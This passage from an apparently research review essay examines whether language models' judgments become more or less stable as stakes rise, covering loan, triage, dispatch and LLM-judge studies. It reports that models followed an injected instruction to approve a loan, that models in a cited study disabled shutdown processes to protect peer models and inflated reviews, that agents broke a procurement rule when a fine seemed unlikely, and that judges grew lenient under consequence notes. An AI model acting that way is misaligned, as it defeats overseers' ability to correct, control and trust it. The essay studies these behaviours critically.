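Chun and Elkins (2026), in *The Paradox of Robustness*, found even greater stability when written rules governed the decision. They gave eight models decisions in healthcare, finance and education, each with either an emotional story or a neutral passage of similar length. In one case a family faced losing its home, but the applicant's credit score was 672 and the lender required 680. The stories had almost no effect on the models' decisions, with a Cohen's *h* of 0.003, or about 0.15 percentage points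 when approval rates are near 50%. Chun and Elkins cite human effects of 0.3 to 0.8, or about 15 points or more. These come from experiments with different tasks, so the hundredfold difference between models and people is only a rough guide.

The models usually changed their decision when the credit score rose to 700, so they weren't simply repeating one answer. Some pressure did sway them, since seven of the eight followed an inserted instruction to approve the application regardless of the facts.

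The threshold model explains why a family's hardship could matter so little here. A score of 672 is near the cutoff, but a written cutoff leaves almost no doubt about which side the score falls on. With so little noise in the decision, a modest emotional pull can't change the outcome. By contrast, no rule settles whether to invest in a friend's startup, and a change of wording often changed the advice in that case. Both decisions could ruin someone financially, so a clear rule seems to explain the difference better than the stakes do.

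### Everyday disputes

Model judgments are also unstable in minor matters, which counts against the idea that high stakes cause the instability. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) collected 2,939 posts from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask who was in the wrong. Four models blamed the writer, the other party, both or neither, or answered that they could not tell.

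Small edits, such as changing the weather or removing a sentence, altered 7.5% of judgments. That is within the range of variation between repeated runs, 4% to 13% depending on the model. Changing the narrator's viewpoint, either by having the writer tell the story without the forum's usual language or by having a third person tell it, altered 24.3%. Two reviewers checked a sample of 100 altered posts, including other kinds of edits, and agreed that all of them kept the central conflict.

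Part of the 24.3% may have come from removing the forum's language rather than from changing the viewpoint, because a model that recognizes the forum may give the kind of verdict its users usually give. This would still be a fault, since the writer's conduct is the same either way.

Instability was greatest in ambiguous disputes. The less consistent a model was when it judged the same post repeatedly, the more likely it was to flip its judgment when the post changed, with correlations of 0.37 to 0.71. Judgments flipped most often in disputes where nobody was to blame. These disputes are minor, so judgments can be unstable because a case is close, even when the stakes are low.

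How van Nuenen and Sachdeva asked the question mattered even more. Only about two-thirds of the verdicts stayed the same when they asked for the explanation before the verdict or moved the instructions to a different part of the prompt. This test gave rare verdicts as much weight as common ones, so the share may be higher for ordinary posts.

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) reports two biases that appeared in both serious dilemmas and everyday ones adapted from Reddit posts. The models favored doing nothing over acting more strongly than people did. Most of them also leaned toward answering "no", so their advice could reverse when the question asked whether to refrain from an action instead of whether to take it. "Amplified" in the title refers to the comparison with people, not to higher stakes.

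### Why these rates do not give a slope

Wording changed 32.4% of high-stakes recommendations in FrameBench-HPS and 24.3% of judgments about everyday quarrels. The difference of about eight percentage points doesn't measure the effect of higher stakes, for reasons shown in the next table.

| Study | Subject | What changed | Possible answers | Decisions that changed | Changes without the factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
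| Zhang and colleagues | Health, money, careers, legal rights | Chance of success or of failure | 3 | 32.4% | 7.1% (identical prompt, three models) |
| Hwang and colleagues | Dilemmas, patients, court cases, role conflicts | Emphasis on a value | 2 | 36–47% | 18–22% (paraphrase) |
| van Nuenen and Sachdeva | Everyday quarrels | Narrator's viewpoint | 5 | 24.3% | 4–13% (identical prompt) |
| Tennant and colleagues | Everyday and riskier dilemmas | Order of arguments | Recommend or not | 13–22% | Not measured |

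The studies vary different irrelevant factors, and there is no common unit for a change of viewpoint and a change from "60% success" to "40% failure". The choice of factor can even reverse the conclusion. The high-stakes rate in FrameBench-HPS is 25 points higher than the rate for small edits to the Reddit posts. If we count only direct reversals in FrameBench-HPS, the high-stakes rate is 24 points lower than the rate for changes of viewpoint.

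The flip rate also depends on how many answers a test allows. If Zhang and colleagues had counted "uncertain" and "no" as the same answer, since neither recommends going ahead, the 1,301 changes between them would not have counted as flips. The flip rate would have fallen from 32.4% to 13% or less, even though the models' answers were the same. Prison sentences measured in months allow far more answers than any of these tests, so almost any disturbance could register as a change.

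Even if the benchmarks used the same factor and the same answers, they would still differ in their models and in how closely balanced their cases are, and both affect the flip rate. GPT-4o-mini alone adds about five points to the average for FrameBench-HPS. Subtracting each study's repeat-run variation would remove some of the noise, but it would not make the factors, models or cases comparable.

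In these experiments on grave matters, almost no decisions changed when a written rule decided the case, but a third or more did when the case was open and the wording favored one side. The experiments don't show whether instability rises with the stakes, because that would require comparing minor and grave versions of the same cases. CONTEXTADAPT's paired dilemmas come closer to that comparison.

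## What happens when only the severity of a case is changed

In one of the CONTEXTADAPT experiments, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi wrote a low-stakes and a high-stakes version of each of 18 dilemmas, with the same professional rule governing both. The dilemmas concerned honesty, confidentiality and autonomy (people's right to make their own decisions) in medicine, law, finance and national security. The researchers also varied whether the text named the profession and whether the model made the decision itself or advised someone else, which produced 144 scenarios in total. Each of 12 models answered every scenario ten times.

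An answer scored 1 if it followed the rule, 0.5 if it hedged and 0 if it broke the rule. The average score was 93.7% at high stakes and 83.4% at low stakes, so the models followed the rules better when the stakes were higher. Naming the profession or changing the model's role moved the average by only about one percentage point.

The ten-point gap comes from a minority of combinations of model, profession and value. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi compared high and low stakes for all 144 combinations. The median difference was close to zero, but in 43 combinations the scores differed by more than 20 points, and 38 of those favored high stakes.

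### More disclosure at higher stakes

The medical dilemmas suggest why. The table gives some of the largest differences.

| Model | Medical dilemma | Score at low stakes | Score at high stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | Honesty | 8.8% | 100% |
| Command A | Honesty | 17.9% | 97.4% |
| Gemma 2 27B | Honesty | 35.0% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Confidentiality | 92.5% | 30.0% |
| Command A | Confidentiality | 96.2% | 53.8% |
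| Gemma 2 27B | Confidentiality | 100% | 73.8% |

In the honesty dilemma, the rule requires the doctor to disclose something to the patient. Llama 3.1 70B always did so when leaving it out would have serious consequences, but hardly ever when the consequences seemed minor. In the confidentiality dilemma, the rule requires the doctor to keep a secret whether the stakes are low or high. Gemma 3 27B nearly always kept the secret at low stakes but usually failed to at high stakes. Ten of the 12 models did worse on this dilemma when the stakes were high.

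Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi think models are more likely to disclose the more severe a case seems, which would explain both results. Disclosure is correct in the honesty dilemma and wrong in the confidentiality dilemma, so this tendency raises one score and lowers the other. Command A and Gemma 2 27B fit this explanation well because each made both mistakes.

If that is right, the overall advantage for high stakes partly reflects which dilemmas the benchmark includes, so it is weak evidence that models judge more carefully when more depends on the answer. A benchmark with more dilemmas about medical secrets could have shown a decline. There is better evidence that severity can change a model's answer even when it shouldn't under the governing rule.

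One exception comes from the national security dilemmas about the duty to protect an institution's information, such as its sources and methods. Greater severity should have made models more willing to reveal this information, but the score for protecting it rose from 9.9% at low stakes to 88.2% at high stakes.

That result, however, depends on which model graded the answers. Three language models graded them, and the middle grade counted. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Command A both gave very low scores at low stakes (9.5% and 2.7%) and high scores at high stakes. GPT-5.6 Luna gave nearly the same score at both levels (75.6% and 75.0%). Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi therefore treat the finding only as an illustration.

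The main result is less fragile. The overall gap is between 9.2 and 11.3 points with each of the three graders, and between 7.1 and 12.3 points when any single dilemma is left out. All three graders were also among the models tested, and Command A scored its own answers about 6.6 points higher than its usual grading pattern would predict. Such a bias should raise the scores at both severity levels, so it can't easily create a gap between them.

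A mistake in the answer key would be harder to detect, because all the graders used the same one. No doctor, lawyer or other professional checked it. Some doctors might think that candor doesn't require mentioning a trivial detail. If so, Llama's 8.8% would partly reflect a reasonable disagreement about the duty. The medical percentages are also consistent with about 40 answers at each level. This suggests that each medical result comes from a single dilemma told in four ways, so it could depend on some quirk of that story.

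The experiment could also have tested whether irrelevant factors have more influence at high stakes, since it combined the stakes with the model's role and the naming of the profession. But Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi report only the average effect of each factor. An average effect of one point could be zero at low stakes and two points at high stakes, or the reverse.

### Ambiguous and violent police calls

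*Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect of an irrelevant factor in both minor and grave cases. The researchers wrote 15 matched pairs of emergency calls in English and Mandarin Chinese. Eleven models assigned each call one of five priority levels, from OMEGA (no officer needed) through ALPHA, BRAVO and DELTA to ECHO (an immediate danger that requires specialists).

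In five pairs, one version mentioned Muslim dress or a Muslim name. In another five, one version described the suspect as a Black man. In the remaining five, one version changed a man to a woman. Each model judged each version 30 times, with small variations in how the caller began and ended the call.

In the six pairs that described violence in progress, such as a stabbing or a hostage situation, the demographic detail moved the average priority by 0.015 levels. In the other nine, which included loitering, an abandoned bag and a person followed home, it moved the average priority by 0.207 levels. The priority shifted by half a level or more in 34 of the 330 combinations of model, pair and language, and all 34 involved these more ambiguous calls.

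Bias nearly vanished in the gravest calls. This fits the liberation hypothesis, but it would also happen if bias depended on how unclear the right priority was, because the violent calls were also the clearest. The instructions told the models to use DELTA for crimes in progress, which settles the priority of a stabbing but not of a man standing near a monument with a backpack.

Two calls help separate the effect of a case's severity from the effect of its clarity. In the first, someone stole a bicycle overnight. The crime is minor and already over, and nobody is in danger. Describing the suspect as a Black man changed the average priority by −0.029 levels in English and +0.022 in Mandarin, and neither change was statistically significant. In the second call, a man leaves a backpack in a subway station and walks away quickly. The bag is probably harmless but could be a bomb, so the stakes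 may be high. This call produced the most consistent bias in the audit. When the man appeared to be Muslim, nine of the 11 models raised the priority in English and eight did so in Mandarin, with average increases of 0.385 and 0.227 levels.

A minor but fairly clear call showed almost no bias, while an ambiguous call with potentially grave consequences showed a lot. This suggests that the bias came from how close the decision was rather than how serious the consequences could be. The evidence is thin, though, because there was only one call of each kind and each used a different demographic detail. The bicycle figures are also averages across models, so increases in some models could have cancelled decreases in others. The bicycle call isn't perfectly clear either, because the instructions list past crimes under BRAVO but also offer a lower level for matters that police can handle by telephone.

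Guey and colleagues also seem to have formed the two groups after seeing the results, since they say the split appeared when they plotted the bias in each call. Sorting calls by how much bias they show will always produce a difference between the groups, so the very small reported p-values mean little.

However, the grouping roughly follows the definition of DELTA in the instructions, so it isn't arbitrary. Someone working only from that definition, which covers "potentially violent suspects or events," might have moved one call that the audit counts as ambiguous, about a drunk man harassing people outside a bar, into the violent group. Based on the reported figures, this would raise the violent group's average shift from 0.015 to at least 0.026, still far below the average for the ambiguous calls.

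Chance may also exaggerate the contrast. The averages ignore the direction of each shift, so random differences add up instead of cancelling. Suppose a model chooses each of two neighboring levels half the time, and the demographic detail has no effect. With 30 independent runs of each version, the two averages would still differ by about 0.10 levels, which is half the figure for the ambiguous calls. Chance would produce almost no difference in the violent calls, because the models consistently chose DELTA. The 34 large shifts are better evidence than the averages, because under the same assumptions chance would almost never produce a shift of half a level.

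The scale could hide bias in the violent calls too. DELTA covers everything from a street fight to a hostage situation, and dispatchers use ECHO for fewer than 0.01% of real calls. A model might judge a stabbing considerably more urgent when the suspect is Black and still choose DELTA for both versions of the call. The audit shows that police would receive the same priority code, which matters in practice, but it doesn't show that race had no influence on the model's assessment.

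### Severity combined with a personal relationship

*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) tested six models on cases in which someone witnesses a fraud, a burglary or an assault. Each crime had four levels of severity. The assault ranged from a shove in a hallway to a beating that broke bones. The offender was a stranger to the witness, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative. Each model answered whether reporting the crime was right, whether people would report it, and whether the model itself would.

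All six models favored reporting more often as the crime became more serious and less often as the relationship became closer. The study doesn't test whether the relationship had less influence when the crime was grave, which is the question that matters here. Its statistical analysis covers the moral language in the models' explanations and assumes that one step in severity has the same effect for a stranger as for a brother.

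The answer would also be hard to interpret because the models, when answering for themselves, chose to report in more than 90% of cases on average. That leaves little room for the relationship to affect their choices about the worst crimes. A family tie may also be a relevant factor in the decision.

Studies that vary severity along with many other factors can have a similar gap. *When Algorithms Meet Ethics* (2026) tested three older models on 5,000 invented business decisions. More severe consequences made the models 11.3 percentage points less likely to endorse a proposed action, while scarce resources made them 12 points more likely to endorse one. These are separate averages, so they don't show whether scarcity had more influence when the consequences were severe. A model that becomes more cautious about a harmful plan may also be responding to a good reason.

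### Medical triage

Triage, the decision about how soon a patient needs care, has levels of severity built in. Many studies report that models make more mistakes with urgent patients. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, for example, ChatGPT-5.5 recommended care that was not urgent enough in 4.7% of respiratory cases overall and 8% of high-risk ones. Grok 4.1 did so in 13.3% and 22%. These figures measure accuracy rather than stability. Advice can't be too relaxed for a patient who can safely stay at home, so this kind of error will tend to be more common among urgent cases even if the model's judgments are no less stable there.

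The most useful study here also varied irrelevant details. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested the health service that OpenAI launched in January 2026. They wrote 60 patient descriptions, and three physicians decided whether each patient should stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see one within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department. Half of the cases were clear, with one correct answer, and the other half, which the study calls edge cases, had two acceptable neighboring answers.

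Each description had 16 versions, which varied the patient's race and sex, whether the patient faced an obstacle such as lack of transportation, and whether someone else had offered an opinion ("My friend said it's nothing serious"). The table compares results without and with each detail. The clear cases are those in which the patient needed care within 48 hours or immediately.

| Detail | Clear cases: advice not urgent enough | Edge cases: advice changed |
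|---|---|---|
| Someone else's opinion | 17.9% without, 13.4% with | 3.3% without, 13.3% with |
| Obstacle to getting care | 17.0% without, 14.3% with | 7.1% without, 9.6% with |
| Patient's race | 14.3% white, 17.0% Black | 9.6% white, 7.1% Black |
| Patient's sex | 14.3% men, 17.0% women | 7.5% men, 9.2% women |

The only statistically significant effect was that of another person's opinion in edge cases. Ramaswamy and colleagues told the journal's reviewers that such an opinion can shift the advice when two answers are defensible, but that strong clinical signs counteract it when only one is, an explanation that is essentially the threshold model.

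The two columns measure different things, however. The edge-case column counts any change from the advice ChatGPT Health gave a white man without the added details, while the clear-case column counts only advice that was not urgent enough. Some of the added opinions were reassuring and others were alarming, so they could have changed the advice in many clear cases, in opposite directions, without changing the total much. The results for race are also imprecise, compatible with anything from an 8-point advantage for Black patients to a 14-point disadvantage.

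The averages can rule out very little, as one emergency case shows. The case described a young man with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, and included his laboratory results. ChatGPT Health advised waiting in one of the eight versions with a white patient and four of the eight with a Black patient. With so few versions, that difference could easily be due to chance, but it could also reflect a substantial bias.

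The study's best-known finding is that ChatGPT Health gave advice that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergency responses. This figure comes from only two medical conditions, and 28 of the 33 errors concerned the same asthma attack. In a further test, the service recognized all 128 versions of four textbook emergencies, such as a stroke. The 52% figure is therefore weak evidence that models generally judge worse as urgency rises.

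### The form of the answer

The way the researchers asked for an answer may also explain part of the emergency result. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the same 60 cases to six other models and varied the wording of the message and the form of the reply. Overall accuracy changed by only a few points. But in the four emergency descriptions, 17% of replies were not urgent enough with the original prompt, compared with 50% when the models answered a patient-style message in their own words and 21% when they answered the same message with a single letter.

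The answer scale is a likelier cause of this result than an irrelevant factor that matters more in grave cases. All the free-text replies that counted as errors told the patient to get care the same day, which falls between "within 24 to 48 hours" and "go to the emergency department now." The graders recorded them as the less urgent option. Same-day advice causes no such problem when the correct answer is to see a doctor within weeks, so the format affects the emergency score more even if the advice is equally stable.

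Fraile Navarro and colleagues also tested GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus on the 16 versions of each of two emergencies, asthma and ketoacidosis, described by symptoms alone. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care every time. Claude Opus recommended it in 7 of the asthma versions and 9 of the ketoacidosis versions, and its advice varied most when the description included someone else's opinion.

Physicians considered these cases clear, but a model that sends a patient to the emergency department about half the time is near its own dividing line. The result therefore doesn't contradict the view that bias tends to appear in close calls. Because a case can be clear to doctors but close for an AI model, or the reverse, an experiment on the threshold model needs to measure how close each case is for the AI model itself.

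The share of repeated runs that agree is a better guide to the reliability of a model's judgment than the model's stated confidence. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) found that 95.6% of confidence ratings were high, including the ratings for all 23 emergencies whose urgency the chatbots had underestimated.

### The experiment nobody seems to have run

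To separate the three views, an experiment would have to vary the severity of the case, how evenly balanced it is, and an irrelevant factor such as race. It would then have to report whether race influences the judgment more in some combinations of severity and balance than in others. No published experiment on language models appears to do all of this.

The ChatGPT Health test comes nearest to changing severity alone, since its cases differ in urgency and in how close the decision is, and every case has versions with different irrelevant details. But Ramaswamy and colleagues did not test whether the effect of a detail depended on both urgency and closeness, and their cases would not have allowed a reliable answer. Of the 30 descriptions of close cases, 24 fell between urgent care and an emergency, while only two fell between staying at home and seeing a doctor within weeks. Those two describe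 the same patient, once with test results and once without. The study can therefore show that an irrelevant opinion changes advice in grave close cases, but it has almost no minor ones to compare them with.

### Whether findings about courts should apply to models

Without that experiment, we could draw on the much larger body of evidence about judges and juries. The best reason to do so is that language models learn from what people have written, including their judgments. Guey and colleagues point out that a dispatch model would most naturally learn from past call records, and that researchers have already found racial and economic bias in how human dispatchers handle calls. Hu and colleagues found that models whose sentences were closer to those of real Chinese judges tended to be more biased, which also supports using the human evidence.

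But a model can learn how people behave without behaving the same way. In *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas*, the models predicted that people would report a crime only about half the time, and much less often when the offender was close to them. These predictions agreed well with four human raters' judgments on a small sample. But the models' own decisions were much closer to what they had called right. A model could likewise predict that jurors would treat a Black defendant more harshly without doing so itself.

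After a model has learned from human text, developers usually train it further to make it more helpful and less harmful. Differences in this further training may affect how far a model's decisions depart from its predictions about people. The training may also have its strongest effect on grave or racially charged content, because developers worry most about harmful answers there. In the dispatch audit, the average priority in English fell by 0.22 levels when a man who had followed the caller home was described as Black. Human dispatchers show the opposite tendency. Guey and colleagues suggest that developers may have over-corrected for racial bias, but their data can't confirm this explanation.

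Safeguards for grave content can be erratic. ChatGPT Health sometimes shows a banner with a link to a suicide crisis line. For one patient with suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared in all 16 versions of the case that described only symptoms and in none of the 16 that added normal laboratory results, although normal results don't make such a patient safer. For another patient, it appeared in all 16 versions with results and only 7 of the 16 without them. Since the banner isn't meant for minor cases, a fault like this could make a system less stable in grave cases than in minor ones, even if its underlying judgments were equally stable in both.

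Several explanations of how people respond to high stakes depend on things a model doesn't have. A judge may be tired by the end of the day or worry about being overturned on appeal, and a juror who has seen photographs of a murder may be frightened of the defendant. A model doesn't get tired between cases and has no career to protect. It could still have learned the pattern of decisions that fear or caution produces in people, but researchers would need to show this for the model in question.

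The threshold model most plausibly applies to both, because it assumes nothing about motives. The audit's contrast between violent and ambiguous calls also has a rough parallel among human dispatchers. Guey and colleagues cite a study of 515,155 police calls in which dispatchers accurately classified 93% of in-progress calls but only 83% of the others. Even so, a list of cases that judges or doctors find close would not identify the cases in which a model is most likely to be biased, since Claude Opus wavered over an asthma attack that three physicians had agreed was an emergency.

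## Whether telling a model the consequences changes its verdict

Even Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi's paired dilemmas change some facts along with the severity. Telling the model the consequences avoids that problem because the case stays word for word the same. If the added statement changes more verdicts than resubmitting the case or adding a neutral sentence does, the stated stakes caused the extra changes.

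The triple-murder experiment tested whether race influences people's verdicts more when the announced penalty is death. Nobody seems to have run that test on language models. The experiments on models test only whether the stakes themselves change the answer.

### Judges that know what their scores will do

Developers often use one language model to judge another's answers, because there are too many for people to read. *Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such a judge changes its verdicts when told what will happen to the other model. The three judges were Qwen2.5-72B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small version of DeepSeek-R1 that writes out its reasoning. Each labeled the same 1,520 answers safe or unsafe under four conditions, for a total of 18,240 judgments.

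In the baseline condition, the judge's general instructions were only "You are a helpful AI assistant." The other three conditions added a two-sentence note about the consequences of the scores. In one, models with consistently low scores would be retrained. In another, low scores would lead to permanent removal from service. In the third, models with consistently high scores would be released to millions of users.

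There were four types of answer: safe and useful, overtly harmful, refusals, and ambiguous. One ambiguous answer, written for a household safety guide, accurately describes how cleaning products react with each other but leaves out the warnings.

The headline result concerns the R1 judge and ambiguous answers to requests from HarmBench, a collection of harmful prompts. R1 called 33.1% of them unsafe at baseline and 23.3% after the note about deployment. (Gupta and colleagues' discussion links this drop to the threat of removal, but after that note the rate was 30.8%.)

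The table averages the detailed results over the three judges and three notes. WildGuard is a second collection of prompts, taken from real use.

| Type of answer | HarmBench: judged unsafe at baseline | HarmBench: change after a note, in points | WildGuard: judged unsafe at baseline | WildGuard: change after a note, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 37% | −5.9 | 40% | −1.3 |
| Overtly harmful | 85% | −2.2 | 78% | −0.8 |
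| Safe and useful | 11% | −2.0 | 3% | +0.2 |
| Refusal | 1% | −0.6 | 1% | 0.0 |

Verdicts on ambiguous answers changed most, as the threshold model predicts. On HarmBench, the notes lowered the odds of an unsafe verdict by roughly 23% for ambiguous answers, 20% for safe ones and 15% for harmful ones. The odds therefore fell about as much for the clear answers, but fewer of those verdicts changed. The judges improved on the safe answers, wrongly flagging fewer of them as unsafe.

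### How much the counts prove

Gupta and colleagues compared 72 combinations of judge, note, type of answer and collection with the baseline. They report that 58 went in the lenient direction, which would happen by chance less than once in a thousand tries. But the 58 include combinations in which nothing changed. Their detailed results show 46 more lenient, 10 unchanged and 16 stricter, which would make that count 56 rather than 58. Six of the unchanged combinations involve refusals that Qwen never called unsafe at baseline, so its verdicts on them could not have become more lenient.

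Leaving out the unchanged combinations, 46 of 62 are lenient, which is far from an even split. The larger problem is that the combinations aren't independent. The three notes share a baseline, so a judge that happened to be strict in the baseline run will look lenient after all three. The 72 combinations rest on only 24 baselines. Averaging the three notes for each baseline gives 17 lenient results, 5 stricter and 2 unchanged. Chance would produce a result that lopsided about once in 120 tries, and even this overstates the evidence, because all three judges read the same answers.

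Nearly all of the net shift toward leniency also comes from one collection, HarmBench, where 30 of the 33 changes were lenient, compared with 16 of 29 on WildGuard. Gupta and colleagues report an average shift of 2.2 to 3.5 points for each combination of judge and note across both collections, but the averages calculated from their detailed results range from 0.3 to 2.6 points, all still toward leniency.

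The notes made the judges stricter toward refusals in a third collection, of general questions, which the 72 combinations omit. DeepSeek-V3 called 55% of these refusals unsafe at baseline and 66% after the note about removal. The notes therefore did not always make the judges more lenient.

The experiment most needed a condition with a neutral note. The baseline had no extra text, while every other condition had a passage headed "IMPORTANT CONTEXT" that mentioned an evaluation, which might itself lead a model to recognize a test. Harmless rewording can also change verdicts. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), rephrasing the judge's instructions changed the preferred answer for two of ten questions with one model and three of ten with another. It also generally made verdicts less consistent, particularly on questions that were already borderline. *JudgeSense* (2026) compared how often each of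 25 judges agreed with itself when a prompt was reworded and when it was repeated exactly. Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks.

Gupta and colleagues did not rerun the baseline, although they ran R1 at a setting that makes its output vary. The 9.8-point drop is about 15 of 150 answers. If one verdict in five changed on a rerun, chance alone would typically move the total by five or six answers. A drop of 15 would be surprising in a comparison chosen in advance, but it is less surprising as the largest of 72 comparisons. With the same note, R1 became 2.4 points stricter on WildGuard's ambiguous answers.

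### Leniency when high scores lead to wide deployment

The deployment note made judges more lenient, which Gupta and colleagues called a paradox. They had expected it to make judges stricter, since a harmful model would reach millions of people. They suggest that training on human approval inclines models to avoid conflict whenever an evaluation seems important, whatever the consequences.

The result is less paradoxical if the judge favors the other model. A lenient verdict saves that model from retraining or removal and leads to its wider deployment, so a judge that favored it would be lenient after all three notes. Such favoritism is possible. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, all eight models tested took steps to protect another model without being asked, such as disabling a shutdown process. According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026),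 they also inflated performance reviews. However, those models had information about past dealings with the other model, and Gupta and colleagues' judges did not.

The detailed results also show a smaller average shift toward leniency when the alternative is permanent removal (1.3 points) than when it is retraining (2.2 points), whereas favoritism should produce the opposite pattern. Any added note might have had much the same effect. A note announcing that *high* scores lead to shutdown would help distinguish favoritism from conflict avoidance, because only favoritism would then make a judge stricter.

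### What a keyword search can show

Gupta and colleagues also searched R1's written reasoning in the 4,560 judgments made after a note. They looked for terms such as "retrain," "shut down," "millions of users" and "consequence," and found none. They concluded that the bias acts before the written reasoning begins, and that inspecting the reasoning cannot reveal it.

The search shows only that R1 didn't write those words, and it would miss a paraphrase such as "taken offline." It also can't show that the note influenced R1 without R1 mentioning it, because the evidence for any influence comes from the verdicts, which have the weaknesses described above.

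A count of exactly zero is odd, because the list included "consequence" and "production," words likely to appear occasionally in thousands of passages about harmful requests even if R1 had ignored the note. An error in the search, or in how the researchers saved the reasoning, would also produce a zero.

There is better evidence that a judge's explanation can omit a factor that influenced its verdict. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad (2026) attached irrelevant labels to answers, such as an author's age or ethnicity, and checked whether six judges mentioned them in their explanations. On creative writing, some labels changed many verdicts but appeared in none of the explanations.

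But written reasoning sometimes shows what influenced a verdict. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, gave AI judges tools for checking whether another AI system had completed a task, along with a false note that an expert had already reviewed the work. The note overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts. In most of the cases where the two Claude models abandoned a correct verdict, they had investigated and stated the correct conclusion before deferring to the expert. A person reading the record could notice this.

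### Evidence from newer models

No published study appears to have repeated Gupta and colleagues' experiment on current frontier models. Brown and colleagues included Claude Opus 4.7 among their judges but didn't tell the judges of any consequences. Their results also give little reason to expect general leniency, since on four of five datasets it was easier to make judges fail good work than pass bad work. Two other studies come closer to Gupta and colleagues' experiment because they vary the consequences of the answer.

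*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested twelve models acting as a company's purchasing assistant. A regulation required suppliers to hold an environmental certificate, and certified suppliers charged nearly twice as much. In a side experiment, the purchase was routine, such as toner, or safety-critical, such as fire extinguishers and fall harnesses. The share of purchases that followed the rule differed by no more than eight percentage points in almost every comparison, and in no consistent direction.

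This is only weak evidence that stakes don't matter. Each configuration had 25 trials, too few to detect a modest effect in any one model. The certificate also concerns a supplier's environmental management, not the safety of its harnesses, so a model had little reason to insist on it more for a harness than for toner. And the experiment varied the item being bought, not what the model was told about the consequences.

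The instructions in the main experiment did include a consequence, and it had a large effect on some models. Gemini 3 Flash followed the rule every time when no penalty was mentioned, but only 34% of the time when the instructions added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400. Gemma 4 31B fell from 100% to 48%, while five of the twelve models did not change. The fine was no larger than the saving from the cheapest uncertified supplier, so breaking the rule paid, but the regulation still required a certified supplier regardless of the fine.

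Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side Is Not Enough*, gave five recent models documents containing a false claim, on subjects where the models had reliably shown they knew the truth. The researchers kept each document the same and varied who would rely on it. One document recommended the wrong emergency procedure for a stab wound to the chest. The user wanted help using it to expand personal study notes in the low-stakes version, and to update an emergency department's protocol in the high-stakes version.

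Only Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were less willing to carry out the high-stakes requests. The models pointed out the false claim about equally often at both levels of stakes. This stability is not reassuring, because they pointed out the most plausible false claims only about a quarter of the time.

### Proper caution and an altered verdict

Sonnet 5 may be responding properly to the stakes when it declines to put a doubtful claim into a hospital protocol but helps with someone's study notes. A decision depends on how strongly the evidence supports a conclusion and on how much support one needs before acting. Telling a model the consequences can give it good reason to require more support, but not to read the same evidence differently. A doctor should see the same thing in a scan whether the treatment is a pill or major surgery, but may reasonably order a second scan before the surgery.

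Proper caution can therefore mean asking for more evidence, passing the case to a person, or declining to answer. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) similarly argues that when an AI judge's scores change a medical workflow or model, the amount of independent evidence required should increase with the clinical risk, the number of people affected and how hard the change is to reverse.

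Gupta and colleagues' judges had to answer "safe" or "unsafe," so they could express caution only by changing the verdict. Weighing the consequences could justify some leniency after the notes about retraining and removal, because a false alarm does more harm when it may shut down a sound model. After the deployment note, it would make a judge stricter, because passing a harmful answer is the worse mistake when millions of users are at risk.

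Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, measured the two parts of a decision separately. They gave models factual questions and announced a score of +1 for a correct answer, −*λ* for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. If *c* is the model's chance of being right, answering is worth *c* − (1 − *c*)*λ* on average, so the model should answer only when

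*c* ≥ *λ* / (1 + *λ*).

With a penalty of 1, the model should answer only if it is at least 50% sure. That threshold rises to 91% with a penalty of 10 and 99% with a penalty of 100. A model that is 70% sure should therefore answer in the first case and decline in the other two.

The models' stated confidence barely changed as the penalty rose, which is correct because the questions were the same. But the models also kept answering almost every question, when they should have declined more of them. When Wang and colleagues applied the formula to the models' stated confidence, all ten models lost fewer points on the hardest questions. Telling the models to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference.

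The models kept the same view of the evidence but took no extra care, which is the opposite failure from changing the verdict. They may do better when given an explicit standard than when they have to work one out from a penalty. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Gemma 3 27B declined more questions when its instructions set a higher confidence threshold, but it gave its own confidence only about two-thirds of the weight it should have.

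## What this means for using models in consequential decisions

If a model doesn't check its judgments more carefully when mistakes would do more harm, the people who use it have to. Courts, dispatch centers and hospitals must decide which of its judgments to review, and the flip rate alone is a poor basis for that decision.

Suppose an agency uses a model for 10,000 minor decisions and 100 grave ones. All the figures in this table are invented.

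| | Minor decisions | Grave decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 10,000 | 100 |
| Flip rate | 4% | 2% |
| Expected flips | 400 | 2 |
| Harm per flip | 1 unit | 500 units |
| Total expected harm | 400 units | 1,000 units |
| Expected harm per decision | 0.04 units | 10 units |

The model's judgments flip half as often on the grave decisions, yet those decisions account for most of the expected harm. Their flip rate would have to fall to 0.8% for grave and minor decisions to carry equal expected harm. If the agency has capacity for 100 reviews, reviewing the grave decisions could prevent up to 1,000 units of harm, while reviewing 100 minor ones at random could prevent about 4. So grave decisions can warrant more protection even if the liberation hypothesis is right and judgments about them are steadier.

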